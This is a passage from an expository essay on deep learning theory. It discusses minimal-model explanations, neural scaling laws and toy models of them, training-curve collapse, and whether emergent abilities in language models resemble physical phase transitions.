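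They also distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful to a network. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. The clock formula is behaviourally faithful to any network that adds correctly, but it gets the steps of a pizza network wrong.

By this standard, a minimal model is deliberately unfaithful. The lattice gas describes the behaviour of water molecules very poorly, but that matters only to someone who wants to know about the molecules. Mechanistic explanations say how a particular network gets from 100 and 20 to 7, while minimal-model explanations say why networks that reach that answer by different methods share some pattern. Simon and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, with interpretability as the biology of deep learning and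 their mathematical theory as its physics.

The two kinds of explanation also depend on each other. Nanda and colleagues could describe their network in a few lines because they showed that nearly everything else in it could be removed. One way of breaking down its outputs gives 12,769 components for each possible answer, and removing all but 40 of them improved the loss. This shows that the other components are irrelevant, but only in that network. Extending the result to other networks requires evidence that they work the same way, or an argument that the differences don't matter.

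McCracken and colleagues' template doesn't specify the intermediate steps, so it covers more networks than the clock formula does but can't be used to predict what a given network will do when damaged. Ayonrinde and Jaburi would want those steps specified before calling the template an explanation of that network.

The number of frequencies that networks use for modular addition comes close to having a minimal-model explanation. In clock networks, pizza networks and plain networks, this number grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues prove that a few frequencies chosen at random are usually enough. By their formula, with modulus 113, six frequencies give at least a 90% chance that the correct answer outscores every other answer by more than a tenth of its own score. With a modulus ten thousand times larger, 13 are enough. It hardly matters which frequencies the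 network uses, or whether it combines them as a clock network or a pizza network does.

However, networks with a single hidden layer that receive the numbers directly, without first learning a position for each, use every available frequency (56 for modulus 113). Adding a layer or learned positions reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. Their calculation shows that a few frequencies are enough for a network to add reliably, but it doesn't explain why some networks learn only a few while others learn all 56.

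## What do scaling laws show to be irrelevant?

One can predict a language model's average loss quite well without knowing anything about its circuits. The prediction needs only the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words that make up a text.) The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because the next word can't always be predicted. A and B are constants, and a and b are the scaling exponents. Researchers find all five numbers by fitting the formula to the losses of models they have trained.

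With a = 0.34, multiplying the number of parameters by 10 reduces the term A/N^a to 10^(−0.34), or about 46%, of its original value. Multiplying it by 100 reduces the term to about 21%. The other two terms don't change.

The formula has no terms for the layers, the activation function, the optimizer or the subject of the text. These details may still affect the five constants, as the chemistry of water affects its viscosity. Simon and colleagues list scaling laws beside Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which people also found by measurement before anyone could derive them. We need to know which details change which constants, and why the curve has this form, to find out what scaling laws show to be irrelevant.

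### Fitting five constants

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues fitted a simpler law to language models, in which the whole loss is proportional to N^(−0.076). In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues used the formula above for the Chinchilla family of models and reported a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Much of the gap between 0.076 and 0.34 can come from the floor E. Suppose that E is 1.8, A/N^a is 0.7 and there is so much text that the last term is negligible. The loss is then 2.5. Multiplying the number of parameters by ten reduces A/N^a to 0.32 and the loss to 2.12. Fitting a power law to these two losses without subtracting the floor gives an exponent of 0.07.

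Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed Hoffmann's data from the published plots and refitted the formula. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that the published constants were rounded enough to bias the predictions. Confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required more than 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The new fit gives exponents of about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data.

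These fits are delicate because a change in one constant can partly compensate for a change in another. Hoffmann's procedure, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes, therefore starts from a grid of 4,500 guesses and keeps the best result. The formula itself may also be slightly wrong. *Skaling* (2026) tests a law in which N and D interact instead of contributing separate terms. On a large collection of language models called Farseer, both laws account for more than 99% of the variation in loss, but the law with the interaction has only about a third of the error when extrapolated to larger models. So a very good fit isn't strong evidence that a formula has the right form, and a difference of a few hundredths between two published exponents may not mean much.

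### Which changes affect the exponent?

Compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training, is roughly 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When engineers divide compute between parameters and data in the best way, the reducible loss L − E is again a power law in compute. Suppose a new design reaches the same loss as the old one with 20% less compute. If the reduction is 20% at every scale, the design has changed only the constant factor in this power law, but if the reduction grows with scale, it has changed the exponent.

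The conventional view, which goes back to Joel Hestness and colleagues in 2017, is that a better architecture changes a scaling law's constant but not its exponent. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, tested this by training eight kinds of transformer at a range of sizes. Some changes behaved as expected. Making the network deeper and narrower saved about the same fraction of compute at every scale, and so did giving repeated layers separate weights instead of shared ones.

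Two other changes affected the exponent. One is an operation between blocks of layers that rescales the signal and adds back the output of the early layers. A standard transformer needed 1.12 times as much compute to match a network with this operation at 10^18 operations, and 1.25 times as much at 10^20. The other change is to start training with fewer layers and copy some of them partway through. When a network had both changes, the standard transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match it at 10^18 operations, and 1.55 times as much at 10^20.

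These are small changes in the exponent. If an advantage grows from 1.30 to 1.55 while compute grows a hundredfold, the exponent is about 4% larger. Whether the architecture is irrelevant to the exponent therefore depends on how large a difference one will ignore. A theorist might well ignore 4%, but an engineer planning a very large training run probably shouldn't. Chen and colleagues project that the advantage would reach 2.7 at 10^25 operations, though their largest run used about 10^21. That run did slightly better than they had forecast, but they compared it with an extrapolated curve for the standard transformer, not with a transformer trained at that scale.

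They also show how an experiment can make a detail look irrelevant when it isn't. When they trained the network with the added operation using the standard transformer's settings, the improvement in its scaling exponent disappeared. Each architecture needed its own learning rate and ratio of data to parameters. Earlier comparisons that used the same settings for every architecture may have missed similar effects.

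Other results are just as mixed:

- **Architecture.** Kaplan and colleagues had already found that transformers have a better exponent than LSTMs, an older kind of network, because they make better use of long texts. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) describes further cases in which the architecture matches a structure in the task. For example, networks that predict the forces between atoms have different exponents if their design takes account of the symmetries of space.
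- **Optimizer.** With properly scaled settings, a recent optimizer called Muon gives language models about a 40% gain in compute efficiency over the usual AdamW at every scale, which is a change in the constant. But Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured exponents of about 0.31 and 0.12 for two optimizers in a simplified setting, where training adjusts only the weights on fixed random features. They leave open whether this carries over to large language models.
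- **Data selection.** Chen and colleagues repeated part of their experiment on web pages selected for educational content. The exponent improved by a similar amount, and the models' scores on other tasks rose by a constant factor. In image classification, *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) found that merging the categories into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged.
- **Feature learning.** Blake Bordelon and colleagues found that it improves the exponents for training time and compute when the task is hard for the network's initial features, but makes little difference when the task suits them.

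Every broad kind of detail affects the scaling exponent in some setting. But the exponents for ordinary language models vary much less than the models' designs do, and several very simple models offer an explanation.

### Dividing up the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that natural data have fewer dimensions than their format suggests. A photograph of a cup may have a million pixels, but if only the cup's position and rotation and the lighting can vary, a few numbers are enough to specify the photograph. The possible photographs then form a surface with few dimensions, called the data manifold.

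The exponent follows from the dimension d of this surface:

1. Suppose that a network with N parameters divides the surface into about N regions. The width of each region is then proportional to N^(−1/d).
2. Within a region, the network approximates the correct answer with a linear function. If the correct answer varies smoothly, the error is proportional to the square of the region's width, or N^(−2/d).
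3. The loss is proportional to the square of the error, so it falls as N^(−4/d).

An exponent of 0.34 implies that d is 4/0.34, or about 12. In 12 dimensions, dividing the space into ten times as many regions makes each one only about 17% narrower. But the loss depends on the fourth power of the width, so it falls to about 46% of its previous value.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the relation by training student networks to imitate random teacher networks. They could vary the dimension by changing the teacher, and measured it separately from the exponent. They also tested image classifiers and language models. For language, the inferred dimension depends heavily on how one fits the curve, since Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions instead of 12.

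### Learning the common skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, treat what a network learns as a long list of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. A network either has a quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Suppose that the k-th quantum is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). Once the network has learned n of them, it makes avoidable errors only when it needs one of the rest. Their combined frequency is proportional to

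∫ₙ^∞ k^−(1+a) dk = n^(−a)/a

so the reducible loss falls as n^(−a). If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the exponent for parameters is also a. With a = 0.34, a network ten times as large learns ten times as many quanta, but the ones it still lacks come up 46% as often as before.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task with this structure. It has 500 subtasks, each of which asks whether three particular digits in a string of 100 zeros and ones have an even or an odd sum. Some subtasks come up much more often than others, with frequencies that follow a power law. The loss on each subtask fell abruptly at a certain scale, but the average over all of them fell smoothly. (Whether language models gain abilities this suddenly is a separate question.)

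The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues looked at the loss on individual tokens in Pythia, a series of language models of different sizes. If each token depended on a single quantum, the losses should fall into two groups, one for tokens whose quantum the language model has learned and one for the others. They didn't, and the loss on most tokens improved at several different sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta. This may be true, but it makes their model of scaling harder to test, because many small jumps look much like steady improvement.

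### Storing too many features

A network may also need to represent more things than it has dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues built a toy network in 2022 to study how it copes. The input is a list of n numbers that give the strengths of n features, most of which are zero at any one time. The network compresses the list to m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

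h = Wᵀx, y = ReLU(Wh + b)

Here x is the input, h is the compressed version, y is the reconstruction, and training adjusts the weights W and the biases b. Each row of W is one feature's direction in m-dimensional space.

With six features and three dimensions, the network can give three features perpendicular directions and ignore the others, or it can store all six in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In superposition, an active feature produces small false signals in the features whose directions overlap with its own. If the features are active rarely enough, these signals cause less total error than ignoring half of the features would.

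*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses this network to explain scaling. If the network has width m, a direction of length 1 has m components whose squares add up to 1, so each square is 1/m on average. The overlap between two random directions is the component of one along the other, so its square also averages 1/m. If there are many more directions than dimensions, no arrangement can make all the squared overlaps much smaller than 1/m. The false signals are proportional to the overlaps and the loss is proportional to the squared overlaps, so the loss falls as 1/m, halving when the width doubles.

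To test this, they controlled the amount of superposition by adding a training rule that either shrinks the rows of W or pushes their lengths towards 1. They tried three very different frequency distributions for the features. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for all three. With weak superposition, the network did not represent the rarer features, and the loss followed a power law only if the feature frequencies did, in which case the exponent depended on the frequencies as it does in the quantization model.

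Liu and colleagues also found that, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, the loss falls as 1/m only for α up to about 1.5. For larger α, rare features with large overlaps dominate the loss, and the exponent rises to about 2(α − 1). They found this rule by experiment and have not fully derived it.

They then looked at four families of language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the matrix that produces the model's predictions. The average squared overlap between directions was roughly proportional to 1/m. Token frequencies had an exponent α close to 1, which is within the boundary. The part of the loss that depends on model size scaled as m raised to −0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, they inferred an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06.

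This is better evidence than a matching loss curve alone, because they also measured the overlaps that are supposed to cause the loss. But wider language models are usually deeper too, so the measured exponent combines the effects of width and depth. The toy network also has no transformer layers, and real models represent many things besides single tokens.

### A proposed universality class

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate these effects by proposing that the loss has one term that falls as 1/m, another that falls as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, and a third that falls as 1 over the cube root of training time. The depth term arises because many layers do similar work and their errors partly average out. The time term arises because softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities, slows learning as the predictions become more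 confident.

A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12·m²·ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, the parameter count N grows as m³, so a loss that falls as 1/m falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is very close to the measured 0.34. The same formula explains why a network's shape has little effect near the optimum. With N fixed, doubling the ratio of width to depth from its best value raises the part of the loss due to size by only about 6%.

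Liu and Gore conclude that current language models form a universality class with fixed exponents, in which data and architecture change only the coefficients. They use the term more loosely than physicists do, defining the class by its exponents rather than by a coarse-graining procedure with a fixed point. Their formula fits the Pythia, Chinchilla and Farseer models well, but Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values for the main fits and left out models with too little training. When they let the training-time exponent vary for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37.

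They call the class a hypothesis that needs more testing. Chen and colleagues' later results count against a strict version of it, because two design changes altered the compute exponent by a few percent. The results are compatible with a looser version in which the exponents are nearly the same.

### Why one exponent isn't enough

All three models can reproduce an exponent of 0.34:

| Model | What it needs for an exponent of 0.34 | What determines the exponent |
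|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | Data with about 12 dimensions | The geometry of the data |
| Quantization | Skill frequencies proportional to k^(−1.34) | How often each skill is useful |
| Superposition | Width that grows roughly as the cube root of N | The geometry of the network's internal space, and its shape |

The models differ in which details matter. In the quantization model, the exponent depends entirely on how quickly the skill frequencies fall. In the strong-superposition model, the feature frequencies hardly affect it unless they fall very steeply. The data-manifold model doesn't include frequencies. Matching the scaling curve therefore doesn't show that a model's omissions are irrelevant. If it did, the same curve would show both that frequencies are irrelevant and that they determine the exponent.

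So a toy model that reproduces a scaling law is not yet a minimal model. One can choose d or a to fit any exponent, whereas strong superposition predicts 1/m without an adjustable exponent, so its success is more informative. But a different mechanism could also produce 1/m. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier model in which it arises because many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors, which average out.

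Other measurements could tell the models apart, and the simplest is to compare the exponents for parameters and data. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the number of quanta it can learn from D tokens is proportional to D^(1/(1+a)), and the data exponent is a/(1+a). For a = 0.34 this is 0.25, which is close to Hoffmann's original 0.28 but far from the 0.37 in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit. Whether the test supports the quantization model therefore depends on which fit to the same training runs one uses.

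The model can also be changed to avoid the problem. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model usually underestimates the exponent for training steps, and considers a domino model in which the network learns skills one after another at a steady rate. The number of skills is then proportional to the number of steps, so the exponents for steps and parameters are equal. This fits the newer numbers better, but Liu and Gore's cube roots could also explain why the two exponents are nearly equal, so further tests would still be needed.

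Interventions would be more convincing. Researchers could change how quickly the frequencies of topics or words fall from the most common to the rarest in the training text, and train models of several sizes on each version. The quantization model predicts that this will change the exponent, while the strong-superposition model predicts that it will mainly change the constant. Researchers could also vary the width m while keeping the depth fixed, to see whether the reducible loss approaches its limit as 1/m. To test the data-manifold model, they would need to measure the dimension of the data independently and check whether the exponent changes with it.

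Different explanatory models may be right under different conditions. Liu and Gore report that a theory based on the statistics of language predicts a data exponent between 0.14 and 0.19, which matches early training, but that later training follows a steeper curve. They suggest that the data determine the exponent while a language model's predictions are vague, and that softmax determines it once the predictions become confident.

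Researchers can calculate which details are irrelevant in simpler systems. Neuroscience News' *Why Massive AI Models Actually Generalize Better* describes work by Alexander Atanasov and colleagues on ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients to avoid fitting noise in the data. When data is limited, the measured correlations between inputs differ by chance from the true ones. The calculation shows that, with very many inputs, these random errors have the same effect as a change in the penalty. Many details therefore affect the result through one number. But ridge regression doesn't learn features, so the calculation can't show that feature learning is irrelevant in a language model.

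### Training curves that collapse

A stricter test than comparing exponents, which physicists also use, is to measure a whole curve for systems of different sizes, rescale the axes, and see whether the curves coincide. For example, the magnetization curves of Ising models on grids of different sizes collapse onto one another near the critical temperature. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same collapse in the training curves of neural networks of different sizes.

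They rescaled each curve so that training ended at 1 and the final reducible loss was also 1. The scaling formula explains why the results might coincide. To make the best use of a given amount of compute, one has to choose N and D so that

a·A/N^a = b·B/D^b

Now consider a point at which the network has seen a fraction x of its data. The data term is x^(−b) times its final value, while the parameter term is already at its final value. Dividing by the final reducible loss gives

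ℓ(x) = (r·x^(−b) + 1)/(r + 1), with r = a/b

N has cancelled, so small and large networks should follow the same curve. For example, if both exponents are 1/3, every network's reducible loss should be 13% above its final value halfway through training.

Qiu and colleagues trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters to predict the pixels of small images and the moves in chess games. They also trained plain networks on an artificial task. In each case, the rescaled loss curves of the different sizes were nearly identical. When the learning rate fell to zero during training, the rescaled curves of different sizes differed less late in training than the unscaled losses of a single size differed between random seeds. This is possible because each curve is divided by its own final loss. If chance raises a run's loss late in training, it tends to raise the final loss too,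 so the division removes much of the noise that the two losses share.

The collapse failed in several informative ways:

- It failed when wider networks used the same learning rate instead of the one given by the maximal update parametrization. The curves came apart even for small networks whose final losses were almost the same.
- It failed for chess when the amount of data grew as N^1.2 instead of the optimal N^1.02, although this made the final losses only slightly worse.
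- It failed when Qiu and colleagues subtracted a value far from the irreducible loss E.

There is some evidence of collapse in larger and more practical models. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), from the chip company Cerebras, reports that the loss curves of language models collapse onto a common curve when width, depth, batch size and other settings change together, provided that the settings are optimal for the amount of data. The published curves for the Llama 2 models don't collapse, because the models were trained with different numbers of tokens per parameter and differ in other settings. The Cerebras team also used departures from the common curve to find numerical errors during training. *Abra* (2026) reports a collapse for image generators, though their noisy losses make it harder to measure.

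This is the closest scaling research comes to a physicist's test for universality, but it shows mainly that size is irrelevant. Different datasets, architectures and learning-rate schedules produce different common curves, much as a different lattice can change the curve for a magnet. The collapse also concerns only the average loss, and two networks with the same loss may still behave differently. Qiu and colleagues derive the collapse by assuming power laws, so their derivation doesn't explain where the power laws come from. They suggest that theorists could instead try to derive the power laws from the collapse, as the renormalization group gave physicists a common explanation of universality and critical exponents.

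The shape of the common curve could still help to choose between models. With a constant learning rate and a = 0.34, the quantization model has r = 1.34 and b = 0.25, so a tenth of the way through training the reducible loss should be about 45% above its final value. If both exponents are 1/3, as Liu and Gore propose, it should be about 58% above. This difference is large enough to measure in principle, but doing so would require a good estimate of E.

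## Are sudden new abilities like phase transitions?

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but its score on a particular task sometimes stays at the level of guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rises steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of examples and calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It also calls the change a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as freezing or the loss of magnetism. Physicists developed universality classes to explain phase transitions, so if the comparison is accurate, sudden abilities are a natural place to look for minimal-model explanations.

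### Ten tokens in a row

Some of the best-known examples come from arithmetic. In GPT-3, a family of language models from 2020, scores on adding and subtracting three-digit numbers stayed close to zero until the models reached 13 billion parameters. Only the largest version, with 175 billion, succeeded with four or five digits. Such jumps were hard to foresee. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its architecture was the cause. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, did better than guessing without a major change of architecture.

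Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the scoring rule can produce these jumps. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens and that a network gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10:

| Chance that one token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
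|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily as p rises, but the score on a test that credits only perfect answers stays near zero at first and then rises steeply. At p = 0.5, the score on a hundred-question test of this kind would probably be zero.

Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect. If the probability a network assigns to the correct answer on a two-option question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its mark for that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

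Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they gave partial credit for each digit, scores improved smoothly with model size, and when they used more test questions, even small versions did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the abilities that people had labelled emergent appeared under exact match or multiple choice scoring. They also created a sudden ability in networks that reconstruct images by counting an image as correct only if its error was below a cutoff.

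The formula p^10 is a good minimal-model explanation of a steep curve. The score depends on the network only through p, so two networks with the same p get the same score even if they have different architectures or add in different ways. The formula assumes that the network gets each token right or wrong independently of the others. If a network always got either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, its score would be p. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false for language models, but find that curves calculated with it match the published ones fairly well.

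However, the formula doesn't explain why p improves when it does, so nobody can use it alone to predict the size at which a network will learn to add. Wei and colleagues had already considered exact-match scoring, and objected that it doesn't explain why the quality of a model's intermediate steps also jumps. A smooth scoring rule can also mislead. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, point out that a digit-by-digit score treats 22 and 11 as equally good answers to 10 + 11, although 22 is off by 1 and 11 is off by 10.

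Some continuous measures also jump. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Catherine Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones, in 34 transformers. It rose abruptly in every transformer with more than one layer, from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4, after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. (A gain of 0.4 nats means the network typically gives the correct next token about 1.5 times as high a probability.) This jump happened during training rather than between model sizes, but a pass mark can't have caused it. Schaeffer and colleagues don't rule out such cases, and claim only that some of the reported abilities were mirages.

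### What a physicist would ask for

*Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences, calls the phase-transition view of language models "more than just a physics metaphor" and credits Wei and colleagues with making it rigorous. But they use the term for any dramatic change that one wouldn't have foreseen from smaller systems. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) proposes that emergent abilities are thermodynamic phase transitions, but cites only preliminary results. Before assigning a transition to a universality class, a physicist would want:

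1. **An order parameter.** This is a number that tracks the structure that forms at the transition, such as the magnetization of a magnet.
2. **Sharpening with system size.** In a true transition, the change becomes steeper without limit as the system grows. If it stays gradual however large the system is, physicists call it a crossover.
3. **Measured exponents.** These say how quantities grow or shrink near the transition.
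4. **Collapse.** After rescaling, data from different systems fall on one curve.

The exact-match score meets most of these requirements, which shows why they must be applied carefully. If we plot the score for answers of L tokens, instead of ten, against the average number of wrong tokens, L·(1 − p), the curves for different lengths nearly collapse onto a single curve. With one wrong token on average, the score is 0.349 for 10 tokens and 0.366 for 100, and it approaches 0.368 for very long answers.

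Even renormalization can be applied here. If we group the tokens into blocks of b and count a block as right only when all its tokens are right, the probability that a block is right is p^b, where p is the probability for a single token. Repeating the grouping moves any p below 1 towards zero and leaves p = 1 unchanged. Physicists use the same calculation for one-dimensional percolation, where a chain conducts only if every link is intact.

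This is a universality class of answers of different lengths, not of networks. The network's progress, measured by p, can be smooth throughout. To show that a network undergoes a transition, we need an order parameter that describes the network, and we have to vary a size other than the length of the answer.

### Thousands of small networks

Grokking, the delay between memorising examples and learning the rule behind them, is easier to test than the abilities of large language models. Researchers can train thousands of small networks on modular addition and vary the size of the problem by changing the modulus.

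Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, used one small transformer design throughout and treated the modulus as the system size. The fraction of all possible pairs included in the training set served as the counterpart of temperature. Their order parameter compares the variation in the network's internal activity along its five strongest directions with the variation along the rest, so it is large when a few patterns dominate. They trained 50 networks with different seeds for each combination of 13 moduli and ten training fractions, 6,500 in all, and later trained 3,300 more near the apparent transition.

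The order parameter rose more steeply for larger moduli, as it should. Bi and colleagues then calculated a quantity like the one physicists call the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²)

where m is the order parameter and the angle brackets mean an average over seeds. Doubling every m leaves U unchanged, so U depends on the shape of the distribution and not on its scale. If there is a true transition, the curves of U for different moduli should cross at about the same training fraction. They crossed near 0.39 in the first set of networks and near 0.42 in the second. Neither set showed a significant drift with the modulus, though the two estimates differ by more than the spread within the second set.

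The differences between seeds also peaked near the transition. A power law in the modulus fitted the height of this peak much better than a formula that levels off, which is evidence against a crossover. But Bi and colleagues tried only one formula that levels off, and their comparison near the transition used only six moduli.

They don't claim a universality class. They couldn't establish whether the order parameter changes continuously, as in a magnet, or jumps, as density does when water boils, and critical exponents like the magnet's β describe continuous transitions. The largest moduli gave negative values of U, which suggests a jump, but the networks didn't split into the two groups one would expect if two phases coexisted. The moduli also run only from 53 to 397, and attempts to collapse the curves were unreliable.

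Two related studies examine bursts in the gradient during training, which they call avalanches. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the largest bursts grow as N^D, where N is the size of the network, and that D rises from about 0.90 before grokking to above 1. It cites similar bursts in a second task as support for universality, but distributions can look similar without sharing an exponent. For the second task, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026) reports a D of about 1.02, averaged over periods before and after the transition rather than measured at it.

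### Merging hidden units

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, a different group from the Chen and colleagues who compared scaling exponents, apply a renormalization group to the grokking network itself. Hidden units have no positions, so it isn't obvious which ones to average together. Their procedure is as follows:

1. For each pair of hidden units, calculate how much a change in one unit's strength alters the effect of the other on the loss. This is the coupling between them.
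2. Arrange the units in a line so that strongly coupled units tend to be close together.
3. Merge neighbouring units in pairs, which turns 500 units into 250, and add up their couplings.
4. Summarise the couplings by two numbers, the average strength between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours.
5. Do this at 13 stages of training and for five strengths of weight decay, a training rule that shrinks the weights. Then fit a linear formula that predicts the two numbers after merging from the two numbers before it.

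In the fitted formula, each merging step multiplies differences by about 1.57 along one direction and 1.62 along another. Standard formulas convert these factors into five critical exponents, including ν, which describes how the transition sharpens with size. The calculated value of ν is 1/log₂(1.62), or about 1.44. To check this, Chen, Wang and colleagues trained networks with seven moduli and measured how much the time of grokking varied between seeds. The variation shrank as the modulus grew, at a rate that implies ν = 1.40. The other four exponents also agreed with direct measurements to within 10%, and the curves for the seven moduli fell onto a single curve after rescaling.

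This appears to meet all four requirements, but the evidence is weaker than the agreement suggests. The order parameter is the sum of the squared weights, which is well above zero on both sides of the transition. Three of the direct exponents each come from a different short stretch of training. The merging procedure changes the number of hidden units, but the test of ν changes the modulus, so the comparison assumes that these two kinds of size are equivalent. The line of units is also only loosely ordered, since the closest pairs are coupled about twice as strongly as the most distant ones.

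A more basic problem for a minimal-model explanation is that the calculation doesn't show that the details it omits shrink under renormalization. Most of the differences between magnets do shrink, but here differences grow in both of the directions the calculation keeps. It drops all the other details when it reduces the couplings to two numbers. Chen, Wang and colleagues call their account an effective description, which seems fair. It covers one architecture and one task, so it can't yet show that different networks share the exponents.

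### When scattered facts join up

Lubana and colleagues use percolation differently, to predict when a transformer will generalise. They invented a language with 900 entities (such as "man" or "telephone") and 18,000 properties (such as "tall"), divided equally into ten classes. A grammar sets the order of words, and further rules determine which properties an entity can have. The transformer learned the grammar within about 100 training steps, which subjects, verbs and objects go together after about 1,000, and which descriptions suit which entities only later. Its ability to unscramble sentences improved shortly after the second and third of these changes.

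The percolation model represents the descriptions as a graph, with a link between an entity and a property whenever they appear together in training. If "man" appears with "tall" and "walk", and "lawyer" appears with "walk", then a path of links connects "lawyer" to "tall". The neural network could then infer that lawyers can be tall without having seen an example. No path leads from "telephone" to "walk", because telephones belong to another class.

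We can calculate when such paths connect much of a class. Each class has 90 entities and 1,800 properties. If each possible link is present with probability q, an entity has 1,800·q links on average, and a property has 90·q. Going from an entity to its properties, and from those to their other entities, therefore reaches about 1,800·q × 90·q new entities. If this number is less than 1, the paths soon die out. If it is more than 1, a single cluster can spread through much of the class. The threshold is

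q = 1/√(1,800 × 90) ≈ 0.0025

or about 400 links out of a possible 162,000. The number of links needed is proportional to the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties should require about twice as much training.

Lubana and colleagues trained transformers on languages with different numbers of properties. When they divided the training time by this square root, the points at which the transformers began to generalise about descriptions lined up. The training time for unscrambling instead grew as the 1.5 power of the number of properties, so four times as many properties required eight times as much training. The exponent rose to nearly 2 when the language had twice as many entities. They have no explanation for this yet.

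The order parameter is clearer than in the grokking studies, since it measures how often the network gives entities properties they are allowed to have. The square-root relation is also a success, because it follows from a short calculation that uses nothing specific to transformers. But it describes how the threshold changes with size, while a universality class concerns behaviour near the threshold. Percolation theory predicts that, just above the threshold, the largest cluster grows in proportion to how far q exceeds it. Establishing a universality class would require finding this same behaviour in several kinds of network. Lubana and colleagues describe their match with the theory as qualitative, and they average over only three seeds.

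### The luck of the seed

Three seeds may be too few to show what happens near a threshold. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each transformer size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, with some transformers handling the longer numbers well and others mostly failing.

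This makes the usual plots, which show one network per size, hard to interpret. Suppose that 30% of small networks and 60% of larger ones learn a skill. If someone trains one of each, the chance that only the larger one learns it is 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and that result would look like a sudden new ability. The chance that only the small one learns it is 12% (0.3 × 0.4).

In the addition experiments, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the fraction of successful networks generally rose gradually. The one real threshold was the size at which success first became possible, which was about three layers, or two attention heads per layer when Zhao and colleagues varied width instead of depth. Networks had to be larger still before most of them succeeded.

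The scoring rule doesn't explain the two groups. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure, and the two groups remained. They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of language models. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture:

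- When 5% of the data was questions, most of the models with half a billion parameters scored near zero.
- At 10%, these models split into a group near zero, which hadn't learned the answer format, and a group at or above 25%, the level of guessing.
- Above 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or better.
- Models with 1.5 billion parameters did so consistently at 10%.

This experiment is more a test of whether models relearn a format than of whether they know the answers. Retraining part of a finished model also differs from training one from scratch, which would be too expensive to repeat so often. But Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, and these also split into two groups that applied different grammatical rules.

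### One network or many

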